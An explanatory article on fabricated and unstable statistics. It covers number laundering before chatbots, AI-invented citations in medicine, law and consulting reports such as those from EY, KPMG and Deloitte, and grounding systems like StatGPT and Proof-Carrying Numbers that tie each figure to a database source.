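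Nobody has established that AI was involved. Lead Stories does not discuss whether it was, and a person could have made up the citation quickly. The citation's plausible author, real journal and correct-looking volume number are typical of references that chatbots invent, but a human forger would choose them too.

Invented references of this kind have become much more common in medical research. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the rate of fabricated references in the first seven weeks of 2026 was more than twelve times the earlier baseline. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear in large numbers. The auditors suspect language models but do not rule out other causes,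 such as more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

### Bad statistics before chatbots

Invented statistics acquired sources long before language models existed. The sociologist Joel Best collected cases in *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001). In the early 1980s, when reporters asked how many Americans were homeless, the activist Mitch Snyder told them two to three million. He later admitted that the figure had no real basis, but by then newspapers had printed it and other people had cited the newspapers. Best called this process "number laundering", in which people forget after enough repetition that a figure began as a guess.

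Numbers also change as people copy them. Best found a dissertation proposal which stated that the number of American children killed by guns had doubled every year since 1950. The student had copied the sentence from a journal, which had garbled a report by the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The report had found that the annual number doubled once over the whole period. The claim had a real citation at each step, but simple arithmetic could have ruled it out. Even with a single death in 1950, doubling every year would give about 35 trillion deaths in 1995.

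The claim that 90 percent of restaurants fail in their first year spread in much the same way. The philosopher Craig Callender, quoted by Dataconomy, sees even the appearance of non-existent journals in research as the end product of existing trends.

The most obvious change is that inventing statistics has become cheaper. Snyder had to make up his number himself, and reporters had to decide to print it. According to Yesilyurt's first account, the model wrote about 300,000 statistics for less than $10.

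The volume also makes errors harder to correct. Snyder's estimate was famous enough to attract opponents, and in 1984 the US housing department published a rival estimate of 250,000 to 350,000. Parsa and colleagues could trace the 90 percent claim because so many people had repeated it. Few people have reason to investigate a figure for Brazilian marketing budgets, and correcting it would leave the other 299,999 uncorrected.

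A false statistic on an unknown website used to mislead only the people who visited the site. Now a chatbot with automated search can repeat it to anyone who asks a relevant question, as confidently as it states everything else. But people still have to copy the figure into a report, and many of them would not have done so if they had opened the source.

### Why counting sources stops working

A careful person who doubts a statistic often looks for a second source, and this is good practice when the sources are independent. Suppose a website is three times as likely to give a particular figure if it is true as if it is false. Each independent site that gives the figure then multiplies the odds that it is true by three. Starting from even odds, five such sites raise them to

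3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1.

If the other four sites copied the figure from the first without checking it, they would have done so whether or not it was true. The odds that it is true are then 3 to 1, and another hundred such copies would not change them. Copies raise the odds only if the copiers check the figure. If each copier would have caught half of all false figures and passed every true one, each copy would double the odds, and the five sites together would give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 48 to 1. A reader who sees five matching pages cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

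Copies are common even in academic databases. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 study, found 139 questionable papers with signs of undeclared ChatGPT use. The 47 on health and the environment appeared at 102 web addresses, so someone counting search results would have counted each paper about twice. Citation counts are also unreliable. Two researchers passed off a cat as an academic called Larry Richardson, whose 12 fake papers gathered nearly 150 citations within a couple of hours (RNZ, 2025). Google Scholar took a week to detect that the citations were also fake.

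Chatbots may be misled in the same way. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* reports that AI answers about Seer, a marketing agency, mentioned high turnover among its account managers 67 times. The agency traced the claim to a single 2018 review that several directories had copied, and believes the models treated the copies as corroboration. This is plausible, but Seer can see only the answers, not how the models weighed the pages. To counter the claim, Seer published its own figure, a 79.2 percent team retention rate, and Perplexity cited it the same day. The figure covers the whole team, so it doesn't show that the review was wrong about account managers.

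A second chatbot's answer is not independent confirmation if both chatbots found the same page. A respected name on a document does not guarantee its accuracy either. Hale (2026) reports in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* that the consulting firm KPMG put its name to a report containing AI inventions. The OECD and Futurism accounts of Germain's hot-dog test both go back to his own reporting for the BBC, so they count as one source.

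Exact agreement can be a warning sign. Researchers who measure something separately rarely get identical results, as the differing studies of restaurant failure show. If five websites give the same obscure figure to the same decimal place, they probably all got it from the same place. That is harmless if the figure was measured, since all sites that correctly copy an official statistic will match.

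If the restaurant owner finds the 60 percent failure rate on five websites, she should trace each one back until she reaches somebody who counted restaurants. Verification tools can partly automate this work. She also has to open any source a site names, because the source may contradict the figure, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics contradicts the 60 percent.

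## Invented and unstable figures in medicine, law, consulting and government

StateGlobe's invented marketing statistics appeared in a bank's research note and an academic paper. Doctors, courts and government departments also receive figures from language models, and they have to act on numbers such as a patient's risk, a plaintiff's losses or the cost of a health programme. The best-known scandals in these fields involve false citations, which name a source that does not exist or does not support the text. A document can also contain false figures, or unstable ones that change when someone repeats the same question. Any of these faults can occur without the others, and checks that catch false citations often miss false figures.

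### Five scores for the same patient

Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have no serious illness, but a few are having a heart attack. Doctors use simple scores to decide who can safely go home. The TIMI score gives one point for each of seven facts, such as being 65 or older, so two doctors with the same facts will reach the same total.

Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested whether a chatbot would be as consistent. They generated 10,000 imaginary patients from the seven TIMI items and uploaded them to the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4. In five separate conversations, they asked it for each patient's risk score and the weight it had given each item.

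Each conversation produced a different formula. The table shows the weights for three of the seven items, rescaled so that all seven weights add up to 7, and the total for a patient to whom only these three apply.

| Fact about the patient | TIMI | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Chat 3 | Chat 4 | Chat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 1 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Three or more risk factors for heart disease | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
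| Took aspirin in the past week | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| Total | 3 | 2.10 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 3.15 |

ChatGPT-4 treated taking aspirin as raising the risk in four conversations and lowering it in the other. Either direction is easy to justify, because aspirin helps prevent clots but people who take it often have heart disease already. The weights were not arbitrary, though, since in every conversation known coronary disease had the highest weight or tied for it, and aspirin had the lowest or tied for it. ChatGPT-4 seems to have had information about which factors matter more, but not about how much more they matter.

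Over all 10,000 patients, ChatGPT-4's scores correlated with TIMI at 0.90 but differed from the TIMI score in 45 percent of cases. For HEART, a score that rates five items, the correlation was 0.93 and the scores differed in 48 percent of cases. A HEART score of 3 or less means roughly a 2 percent chance of a heart attack, a procedure to restore blood flow, or death in the following weeks. ChatGPT-4 put 2,405 of 10,000 imaginary patients in this low-risk group. Based on their actual HEART scores, 581 of them, about a quarter, were at moderate or high risk, and a doctor who relied on ChatGPT-4 might have sent such patients home.

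The imaginary patients had no outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT-4 or the established scores were more accurate. The disagreement between conversations is better evidence of a problem, because five different risks for one patient cannot all be right. But the 45 percent is probably too high for a real emergency department, because real patients with chest pain presumably have lower TIMI scores on average. Heston and Lewis's patients averaged 3.5, in the middle of the scale, where ChatGPT-4's scores varied most.

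In another test, Heston and Lewis gave ChatGPT-4 a list of 44 facts from each patient's history and examination. At first it assigned several of them a default weight for "convenience" or "brevity", which is a plain case of fabricated numbers. After they changed the prompt to require a separate weight for every fact, the risk scores from different conversations still correlated at only 0.605. A majority of the five conversations agreed on a diagnosis category for just 56 percent of patients.

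Other tests from the same period were also discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, describes an Italian study of 30 cases in which ChatGPT could not reliably apply a standard system for ranking patients by urgency. In a Turkish study of 50 scenarios, it was poor at choosing the exact category but better at identifying the most urgent patients. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests.

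A fixed formula removes the problem of changing weights. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking* (2026) calculated established risk scores from the answers that patients with acute chest pain gave to a computer's questions about their history. These scores performed about as well as scores based on histories taken by doctors. Reassuring HEART scores were wrong slightly more often than the commonly accepted safety threshold of 1 percent, although the margins of error were wide. Unlike the ChatGPT-4 experiments, the study could measure such errors because it tested real patients whose outcomes over 30 days were known.

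### Probabilities before and after a test

Doctors also have to estimate how likely a disease is before they order a test and revise the estimate when the result arrives, and they are often bad at it. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US practitioners on five cases with reference answers from the scientific literature.

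In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave the same cases to GPT-4 and ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows the median estimates in percent.

| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
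| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3–9 | 8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4 | 3 | 10 | 2–11 | 69 | 70 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 | 26 | 20 | 0–8 | 90 | 80 |
| Hypothetical disease | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 95 |

The last case was a basic statistics question. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also flags 5 percent of healthy people, then testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones. A positive result therefore means about a 2 percent chance of disease. GPT-4 got this almost exactly right every time, while the median clinician answered 95 percent.

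GPT-4 could calculate that answer from the numbers in the question. The other four cases described a patient, and the model had to supply the probabilities itself. Its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case, both before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was much more accurate than the clinicians on breast cancer, about as accurate on pneumonia and ischaemia, and less accurate on the urinary infection.

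The ischaemia case is the most worrying for someone who tests a chatbot by repeating a question, because GPT-4's wrong estimates were stable, unlike ChatGPT-4's chest-pain scores. The middle half of GPT-4's 100 answers lay between 65 and 70 percent, while the reference range was 2 to 11 percent. A doctor who asked five times would probably have got five similar answers, all at least five times too high.

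GPT-4's consistency also made it look better in the comparison. In the urinary case, its median estimate before the test was 26 percent, which was further from the reference than the clinicians' median of 20 percent. Yet its average error was smaller, at 26 points against their 32. A quarter of the clinicians had answered 50 percent or more, which raised their average error. The comparison is still fair for a patient who sees a randomly chosen doctor, since that doctor's estimate could be one of those that were far off.

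The question in the urinary case presented the patient as having an infection, but the patient only had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which usually means no infection. Some clinicians noticed, and a quarter of them put the probability after a positive test at 30 percent or lower. GPT-4 apparently accepted the description, much as other models adopted a suggested T-shirt price. A doctor who describes a patient in terms of a suspected disease may get an estimate that merely reflects that suspicion.

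Rodman and colleagues think a model's probabilities, even if imperfect, might help doctors who combine them with their own. That seems reasonable for a case like breast cancer, where the clinicians' median estimate after a positive test was 50 percent and the model's was 8 percent. It would not help with ischaemia, where both medians were near 70 percent, because averaging two estimates cannot correct an error they share. The study is from 2023 and covers only five simple cases, so it is weak evidence of how well today's models estimate these probabilities.

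### A damages calculation in a trust dispute

An unstable figure came up in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a decision of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York. Michael Weber had left a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. In January 2022, she sold the trust's house on Cat Island in the Bahamas for $485,000. Owen claimed that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money.

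His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by calculating what $250,000 would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations. In court he could not recall what he had asked it or say which sources it had used.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then used a court computer to ask Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

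These totals differ by about 0.3 percent. They correspond to growth of between 8.64 and 8.66 percent a year, so a tiny change in the assumed return could account for the difference. But a fund's past returns are recorded, and a spreadsheet containing them would have given the same answer on all three computers. Anyone could also have inspected it. Schopf does not report what the fund returned, so the three totals could all be nearly right or all be badly wrong, even though they are close to each other. Two of them are given to the cent, which is false precision.

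Ranson's own assumptions, which accurate arithmetic would not have corrected, mattered far more than Copilot's variation. He started the calculation at the end of 2004, but the court found that the trust had no authority over the house until January 2008. At a steady 8.65 percent a year, starting in 2008 would have cut the final value by more than $200,000. He also left out the $485,000 from the actual sale and assumed closing costs of $20,000 when they came to $38,070.

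Copilot's figure had no effect on the result, because Schopf had already found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty, which made damages irrelevant, and that Ranson's calculations were unreliable for other reasons. The headline of *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an account by Bond, Schoeneck & King, the law firm that represented the trustee, describes the damages calculation as "generated" by artificial intelligence. But according to the decision, Ranson used Copilot for cross-checking.

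Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It recommended that experts verify them. He took the replies as a sign that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision. The replies are weak evidence of anything else, because Copilot would probably have given similar advice about a correct calculation.

Under the decision, lawyers in later cases before that court must disclose AI-generated evidence, and the court should hold a hearing before admitting it. At such a hearing, New York courts ask whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Ranson insisted that fiduciary experts accept the use of Copilot, but could not name a publication that said so.

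The law professor Eric Goldman doubts that AI needs its own rule. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, he argues that an expert who used a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over so that the other side could check the assumptions, and that a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. That standard would have dealt with Ranson, who had no work to show. It would deal less well with a stable but wrong figure such as GPT-4's 69 percent, because an expert could disclose the prompt and the other side would get almost the same answer by repeating it.

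### The stalled federal rule

US federal courts have considered their own rule, which is still only a proposal. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's testimony must rest on sufficient data and a reliable method, including when the expert has used AI. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to AI output presented without an expert, such as a chatbot's estimate of lost profits that a business owner submits in a federal lawsuit without calling anyone to explain it. The rule would not have changed *Weber*, which was in a state court and had an expert witness.

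According to the law firm Proskauer, an advisory committee of the federal judiciary voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported mixed responses. A few people thought there was no problem to solve yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original wording, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad.

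At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. Under the new draft, whoever offers the evidence must normally provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee's explanatory note lists questions for judges to consider, and several would count against a chatbot's estimate. One is whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, which would have been difficult for the three Copilot totals. Another is whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case at hand. The note also covers cases where nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result. A party could overcome this by showing that the system has a low error rate. This is a sensible standard for numbers.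 A forecasting system with a good record on similar questions could meet it, but a chatbot's single estimate of one company's lost profits almost certainly could not.

The committee rewrote the rule but decided not to put it out for comment again until technology experts had reviewed it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the autumn symposium was to consider whether the courts need such a rule at all. Most recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

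### A doubtful figure in an EY report

In consulting, the clearest case involving both figures and citations is *Points of Attack*, a 2025 report by Ernst & Young (EY) Canada on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. EY's consultants used it to promote cybersecurity services. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, examined the report in its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations*.

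The EY report gave one of the doubtful figures, $200 billion, several times as the size of the loyalty market and then as the value of unredeemed points, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The two amounts could be equal only by coincidence, so the report probably mislabelled the figure at least once, whether it was real or invented. The other doubtful figure was the 72 percent of loyalty programmes said to have reported theft or fraud. Information Age reports that EY first gave this figure without a source, then attributed it to one that was missing from the report's reference list.

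The EY report also had false citations. It cited a McKinsey report that does not exist, and GPTZero found the same citation, word for word, in an obscure financial-technology blog from six months earlier. If EY's writers or their software copied it from there, the fabrication began on the blog. A figure with a nonexistent source then appeared under the name of one of the world's largest accounting firms, the same kind of citation laundering that began with StateGlobe.

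GPTZero treats the contradictions and poor sources as signs of AI, but a careless human author could have produced both. Nobody has shown that a language model invented the $200 billion or the 72 percent, and either figure could have a genuine source, so it is more accurate to call them ungrounded than invented.

EY took the report down and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* misstates the value of the unredeemed points as $200 million, while the other accounts give $200 billion.

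### False citations at KPMG

The KPMG case is better known, but it mainly involves false citations and false descriptions of other organisations. In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how businesses around the world use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations for the KPMG instalment of its *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had an altered title, author or date but seemed to match something real, and 12 were too vague to trace.

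These numbers do not mean that 40 sources were invented. In its table, GPTZero labels 16 of the 28 altered citations as hallucinations and marks the other 12 as uncertain. Some of the faults are small. For example, one citation gives the title of a Walmart page as *AI Analytics with Scintilla* instead of *Introducing Scintilla*.

GPTZero also checked whether the matching sources supported KPMG's claims. A tally of its verdicts shows that the quality of a citation was a poor guide to whether the claim attached to it was supported.

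| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully backed the claim, while 11 of the altered ones did. A reader who checked only that a source exists would have trusted some false claims and rejected some true ones. An accurate citation therefore does not guarantee that the source supports the claim, though five are too few to show that accurate citations are worse than altered ones.

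The false claims were mostly about what companies do. KPMG said an Austrian electricity company used AI agents to manage household appliances, but the source was about the company's investment in a Swedish start-up with a product for businesses. KPMG also said a Japanese railway used AI agents, citing a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The only figure GPTZero questions in its table is the number of people using Doctolib, a French medical booking service. That looks like a real number from about 2022, so it counts as outdated rather than fabricated under the definitions used for published statistics.

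GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors. It says its citation checker is more than 99 percent accurate, according to Fortune (2026), which also notes that critics often accuse AI-text detectors of false alarms. The stronger evidence here comes from the organisations KPMG wrote about, which were in a position to know whether its descriptions were right. Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their AI systems wrongly, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

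KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it, and began an investigation. A language model probably produced the references, since people rarely paraphrase nearly every title they cite. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system KPMG used and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

### Reports that governments paid for

Deloitte's reports for two governments also became known for false citations. In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on its health workforce in May 2025, when the province was short of doctors and nurses. That November, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte had used some of the made-up papers to draw conclusions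 about cost-effectiveness.

A false citation can produce a false figure in a cost-effectiveness calculation, which divides what a programme costs by what it achieves. The figure for what it achieves has to come from research. In a hypothetical example, a retention bonus costs a province $2 million and, according to a cited study, keeps 40 nurses, so each nurse costs $50,000 to keep. If the study doesn't exist, the real number of nurses could as easily be 10, at $200,000 each, or none. A minister who reads only the $50,000 has no reason to suspect one of its inputs. The reported fault in Deloitte's work is in the sources, so it isn't known how far any particular estimate was wrong.

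Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's federal employment department about the system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. These errors did not involve statistics. Deloitte corrected the report in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

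The department said that the corrections left the report's recommendations unchanged. That is reassuring if the report's other evidence was enough to support them, but it also implies that the deleted sources had not contributed to them.

### Whether the numbers changed any decisions

Ranson relied on Copilot, EY's consultants promoted their services with a flawed report, and Newfoundland and Labrador published a health plan based partly on nonexistent research. People who would have decided differently without the faulty material are much harder to find. In *Weber*, the judge explained why Owen would have lost anyway. In the consulting cases, a client who bought cybersecurity services after reading about $200 billion in points might have bought them regardless, and a health department that adopted a retention bonus might have wanted one before it commissioned the report. Officials often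 have a favourite option before a government report arrives.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, measured how an AI's advice influenced doctors working through diagnostic cases. Doctors who used conventional resources scored 75 percent on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85 percent, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

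The advice in that trial clearly improved doctors' conclusions. The trial scored diagnoses and next steps, so it didn't measure how far doctors shift their own estimates towards a model's percentage. If they follow a model's numbers as readily as its diagnoses, GPT-4's estimate of 8 percent for breast cancer after a positive test would help them, but its 69 percent for ischaemia would only confirm the mistake that most of them already make.

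The publicised cases are also only the ones that somebody caught, and false citations are easier to catch than false figures. A checker can search for a cited paper in seconds and find that it does not exist, but has no catalogue in which to look up a start-up cost or a share of loyalty schemes. If 100 published reports each contained a false citation and another 100 each contained a false figure, and checkers caught 30 of the citations and three of the figures, false citations would appear ten times as common in the public record despite being equally common. The scarcity of documented AI-invented statistics in official reports is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

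Detection also depends on whether someone has both the knowledge and a reason to object. Susan Weber's lawyers had a reason to question the damages calculation, and UBS knew what software it used. No particular person or organisation knows what share of loyalty programmes have suffered fraud, and GPTZero noticed EY's figure of 72 percent mainly because EY had cited it inconsistently. If EY had given the figure only once without a source, or had cited the same wrong source each time, the figure would probably still be online.

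The restaurant owner's $412,000 would be just as hard to catch in her loan application. It has no citation for software to check, and nobody at the bank has a reason to dispute it unless the amount looks odd. A loan officer who has financed other restaurants nearby might compare it with those restaurants' bills. An officer without that experience might ask a chatbot whether $412,000 is reasonable, which would put the number into the prompt.

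## Tying each number to its source

The loan officer who asks a chatbot about the $412,000 would get a more useful reply if the model could not make up an amount. Several organisations have built systems in which a language model interprets the question and writes the sentences, but the figures come from a database. The model does not have to produce any figures from memory, though it can still misinterpret the question, and the database may not contain the answer.

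### From a question to a query

The IMF's StatGPT, which it developed with the software company EPAM, works this way. It turns a question into a query in SDMX, a standard for requesting and exchanging statistics that, according to EPAM's *Market Research Society Report*, dates from the early 2000s. StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of notes for AI coding tools that work on the system, lists the steps. For a request such as "Give me the data on Japan's government debt for 2023", they are roughly these:

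1. The software rewrites the request in a standard form.
2. It picks out the country and the period, here Japan and 2023.
3. It searches for indicators that match "government debt", by keyword and by meaning.
4. It chooses a dataset that contains a suitable indicator, and asks the user if several qualify.
5. It checks that the dataset has a value for Japan in 2023.
6. It sends the query to the database and displays the published value.

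The user also gets a link to the source and a list of the processing steps, and can change the country, indicator or period by hand.

The request about Japan comes from StatGPT's *GTDC Portal User Guide*, and it shows how much depends on step 4. StatGPT offers two datasets and recommends the *World Economic Outlook*, but the user in the example picks the other, on "portfolio investment in government debt securities". StatGPT then asks which countries Japan holds these investments in, and suggests the United States, Germany and China. Judging by that question, the dataset covers what other governments owe Japanese investors, not what Japan's government owes, so the user would get a genuine published figure for the wrong debt. The recommended dataset is a better choice, but it includes both gross and net debt, so the user would still have to know which she needs.

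Tebrake and colleagues state that the design delivers the exact published figure "every time". That claim is reasonable for the digits, as long as the software displays the query's result unchanged, but it doesn't cover whether the right series was chosen. StatGPT can also search the web and answer questions from publications, and figures obtained in those ways lack the same protection. Its data coverage is also limited. When Research Live reported on the British trial of chatbots in 2025, StatGPT had no connection to the ONS's data, so it could not have looked up the 1973 growth rates there.

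People who have only an ordinary chatbot can imitate part of the process. According to Conversable Economist, the IMF researchers advise using, for now, a series of prompts that leads the model from the general subject to one dataset and then to the particular figure.

### How often the software finds the right series

The best measurements of this problem come from a prototype chatbot for the European Central Bank's public data. In *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal*, Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues (2025) tested it on 525 questions for which experts had written the correct answers. The chatbot first searched about 1,000 popular data series and, if the results were poor, about 300,000 others. A model then inserted the series and dates into a fixed database query.

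The chatbot's first choice came from the right dataset for 82 percent of the questions, but it was the right series for only 55 percent. Series within a dataset can be very similar. The codes for German and Italian inflation, for example, differ in just two letters. The right series was among the chatbot's top five choices for 79 percent of the questions.

Whenever the chatbot found the right series, it also chose the right dates and so retrieved the right values. Petracca and colleagues call this "value accuracy", but they scored it by checking the dates in the query. They did not measure whether the model copied every value correctly into its answer, and their manual check for invented data was still under way.

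Results for financial data are similar. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), Claude answered 90.8 percent of questions correctly with tools that query financial data directly, compared with 19.8 percent with web search alone. Of 524 wrong answers from eight set-ups with such tools, 213 came from choosing the wrong period, the most common mistake. For instance, a company whose financial year starts in October reports October to December as its first quarter, so a request for "Q1" can return a correct figure for the wrong months. Another 83 errors came from choosing the wrong series, and 22 from mislabelled data in the source.

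### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even with the right series, a model can miscopy a value on its way into the sentence. Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers is a protocol for catching this. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, treats it as a problem of what the screen may display, and puts the check in the software that displays the answer instead of in the model. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves records from a database. Each record, called a *claim*, has an identifier, an indicator, a place, a date, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset's version.
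2. The model writes its answer and wraps each number in a tag containing the identifier of the claim it used.
3. For each tagged number, the checker looks up the claim with that identifier.
4. It converts the number to the claim's unit and compares it with the claim's value, following a policy set in advance.
5. The display software adds a "verified" mark if the comparison succeeds and a warning if it fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

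The policy determines what counts as a match. Under *exact matching*, the stated number must equal the published one. Under *rounded matching*, the two must be equal after rounding to d decimal places:

round(stated, d) = round(published, d).

A policy can also allow other units of scale, such as thousands, or a margin of error if the sentence includes a word like "about". Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and matching to one decimal place for economic growth.

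Suppose the published growth rate for the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7 percent, and the model writes 6 percent. Exact matching rejects the model's figure, and so does rounding both numbers to one decimal place. Rounding both to a whole number accepts it, because 5.7 becomes 6. The table adds two cases.

| What the model writes | Exact | One decimal place | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, with a tag | Verified | Verified | Verified |
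| 6%, with a tag | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4%, with a tag | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 5.7%, without a tag | No mark | No mark | No mark |

The 6.4 percent figure passes the whole-number test because the formula rounds both numbers, so a loose policy can put a "verified" mark on a decimal that is wrong. A simple fix would be to reject any stated number with more decimal places than the policy uses.

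Exact matching has the opposite fault of flagging numbers that are correctly rounded. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave the growth rate as 5.69201612823412 percent. The model wrote 5.69, and the checker attached a warning. To avoid the warning, the model would have had to write all fourteen decimals, which is far more precision than an estimate of a country's output can support.

The last row of the table shows the default, which is to leave untagged numbers unmarked. The 5.7 percent is correct, but without a tag the checker has no claim to compare it with. The default is stricter than it needs to be for that number, but if untagged numbers counted as verified, a model could get a fabricated figure past the checker just by leaving out the tag. Under the stricter default, a correct number with no tag only loses its mark. A model can't mark a number as verified by typing a tick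 either, because the display software decides each number's status, although a hurried reader might still mistake a typed tick for the real mark.

### What Solatorio proved and tested

Solatorio proves that every number the checker marks as verified matches a retrieved claim under the policy, and that every correctly tagged number that matches gets the mark. The paper also proves that a stricter policy can remove marks but never add any, and that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of figures in the answer, so the check adds little delay. The proofs are only a few lines each because these properties follow almost directly from how the checker works.

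The marks guarantee less than the word "verified" suggests, because the checker compares only the number with the claim's value. It doesn't check whether the rest of the sentence matches the claim's indicator, country or date. If a model wrote that unemployment in the Philippines was 5.7 percent and attached the identifier for an economic growth figure of 5.7 percent, the number would pass. The reader could discover the mistake by holding the cursor over the mark to see details of the source.

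In the demonstration, for example, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69 percent, although nothing in the retrieved record called the figure a projection. The checker flagged the rounding, which was harmless, but could not detect the unsupported wording.

Solatorio offers little evidence of how the protocol works in practice, only the demonstration and a remark that, in early experiments, models tagged a reasonable share of their numbers after suitable prompting or a little extra training. The paper doesn't report that share, which matters because if a model tags only half of its correct numbers, readers will see many correct figures without a mark and may learn to ignore the marks.

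However, the protocol is already in use. The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* describes a chatbot for the bank's development indicators that can mark which figures came from its database and which came from the model alone. Other organisations can connect the same software to their own data.

### Google's Data Commons models

Google tried an earlier version of the idea with Data Commons, its collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of system and tested them on 101 questions.

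In the first, they trained Google's open-weight Gemma models to write a short question beside each statistic in an answer. Software sent the question to Data Commons and displayed the result next to the model's own figure so that readers could compare them. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was right about 58 percent of the time, while the smaller model's own figure was right 5 percent of the time and the larger model's 17 percent. But Data Commons returned a figure for only about a quarter of the questions, most often because it lacked the data.

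The second system retrieved whole tables first and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the user's question. About 99 percent of the figures in its answers matched the tables, but between 24 and 28 percent of the conclusions it drew from them were wrong or unsupported, depending on the version. In one case, it correctly reported a median age of 35 but cited it as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families, an error that a reader would miss by checking only the number.

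Google has since made Data Commons available to other models. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) describes a server, released in September 2025, that AI agents can query through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to data and tools. Google has hosted the server for free since February 2026. Developers therefore no longer need a specially trained model, but a general-purpose agent chooses when to query the server and can still write a figure from memory. The World Bank's chatbot combines this kind of connection with Solatorio's marks, which at least show the reader when a figure came from memory.

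### Rules for institutions and authors

These systems depend on agencies publishing data that software can query. Tebrake and colleagues want agencies to open their databases to such queries and to describe each series precisely enough that software can tell it from similar ones. World Bank guidance on preparing data for AI also recommends permissive licences and open standards. Data Stewards argues that AI systems should name whoever produced a figure and, where possible, fetch it from that producer, because copies on other sites are often out of date.

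European statistical offices also have a general code of practice centred on accuracy, reliability and systematic validation. Necula argues that these duties still apply when a language model writes the code that retrieves the data. This reading is sensible and implies checking which series, unit and period the retrieval code selected.

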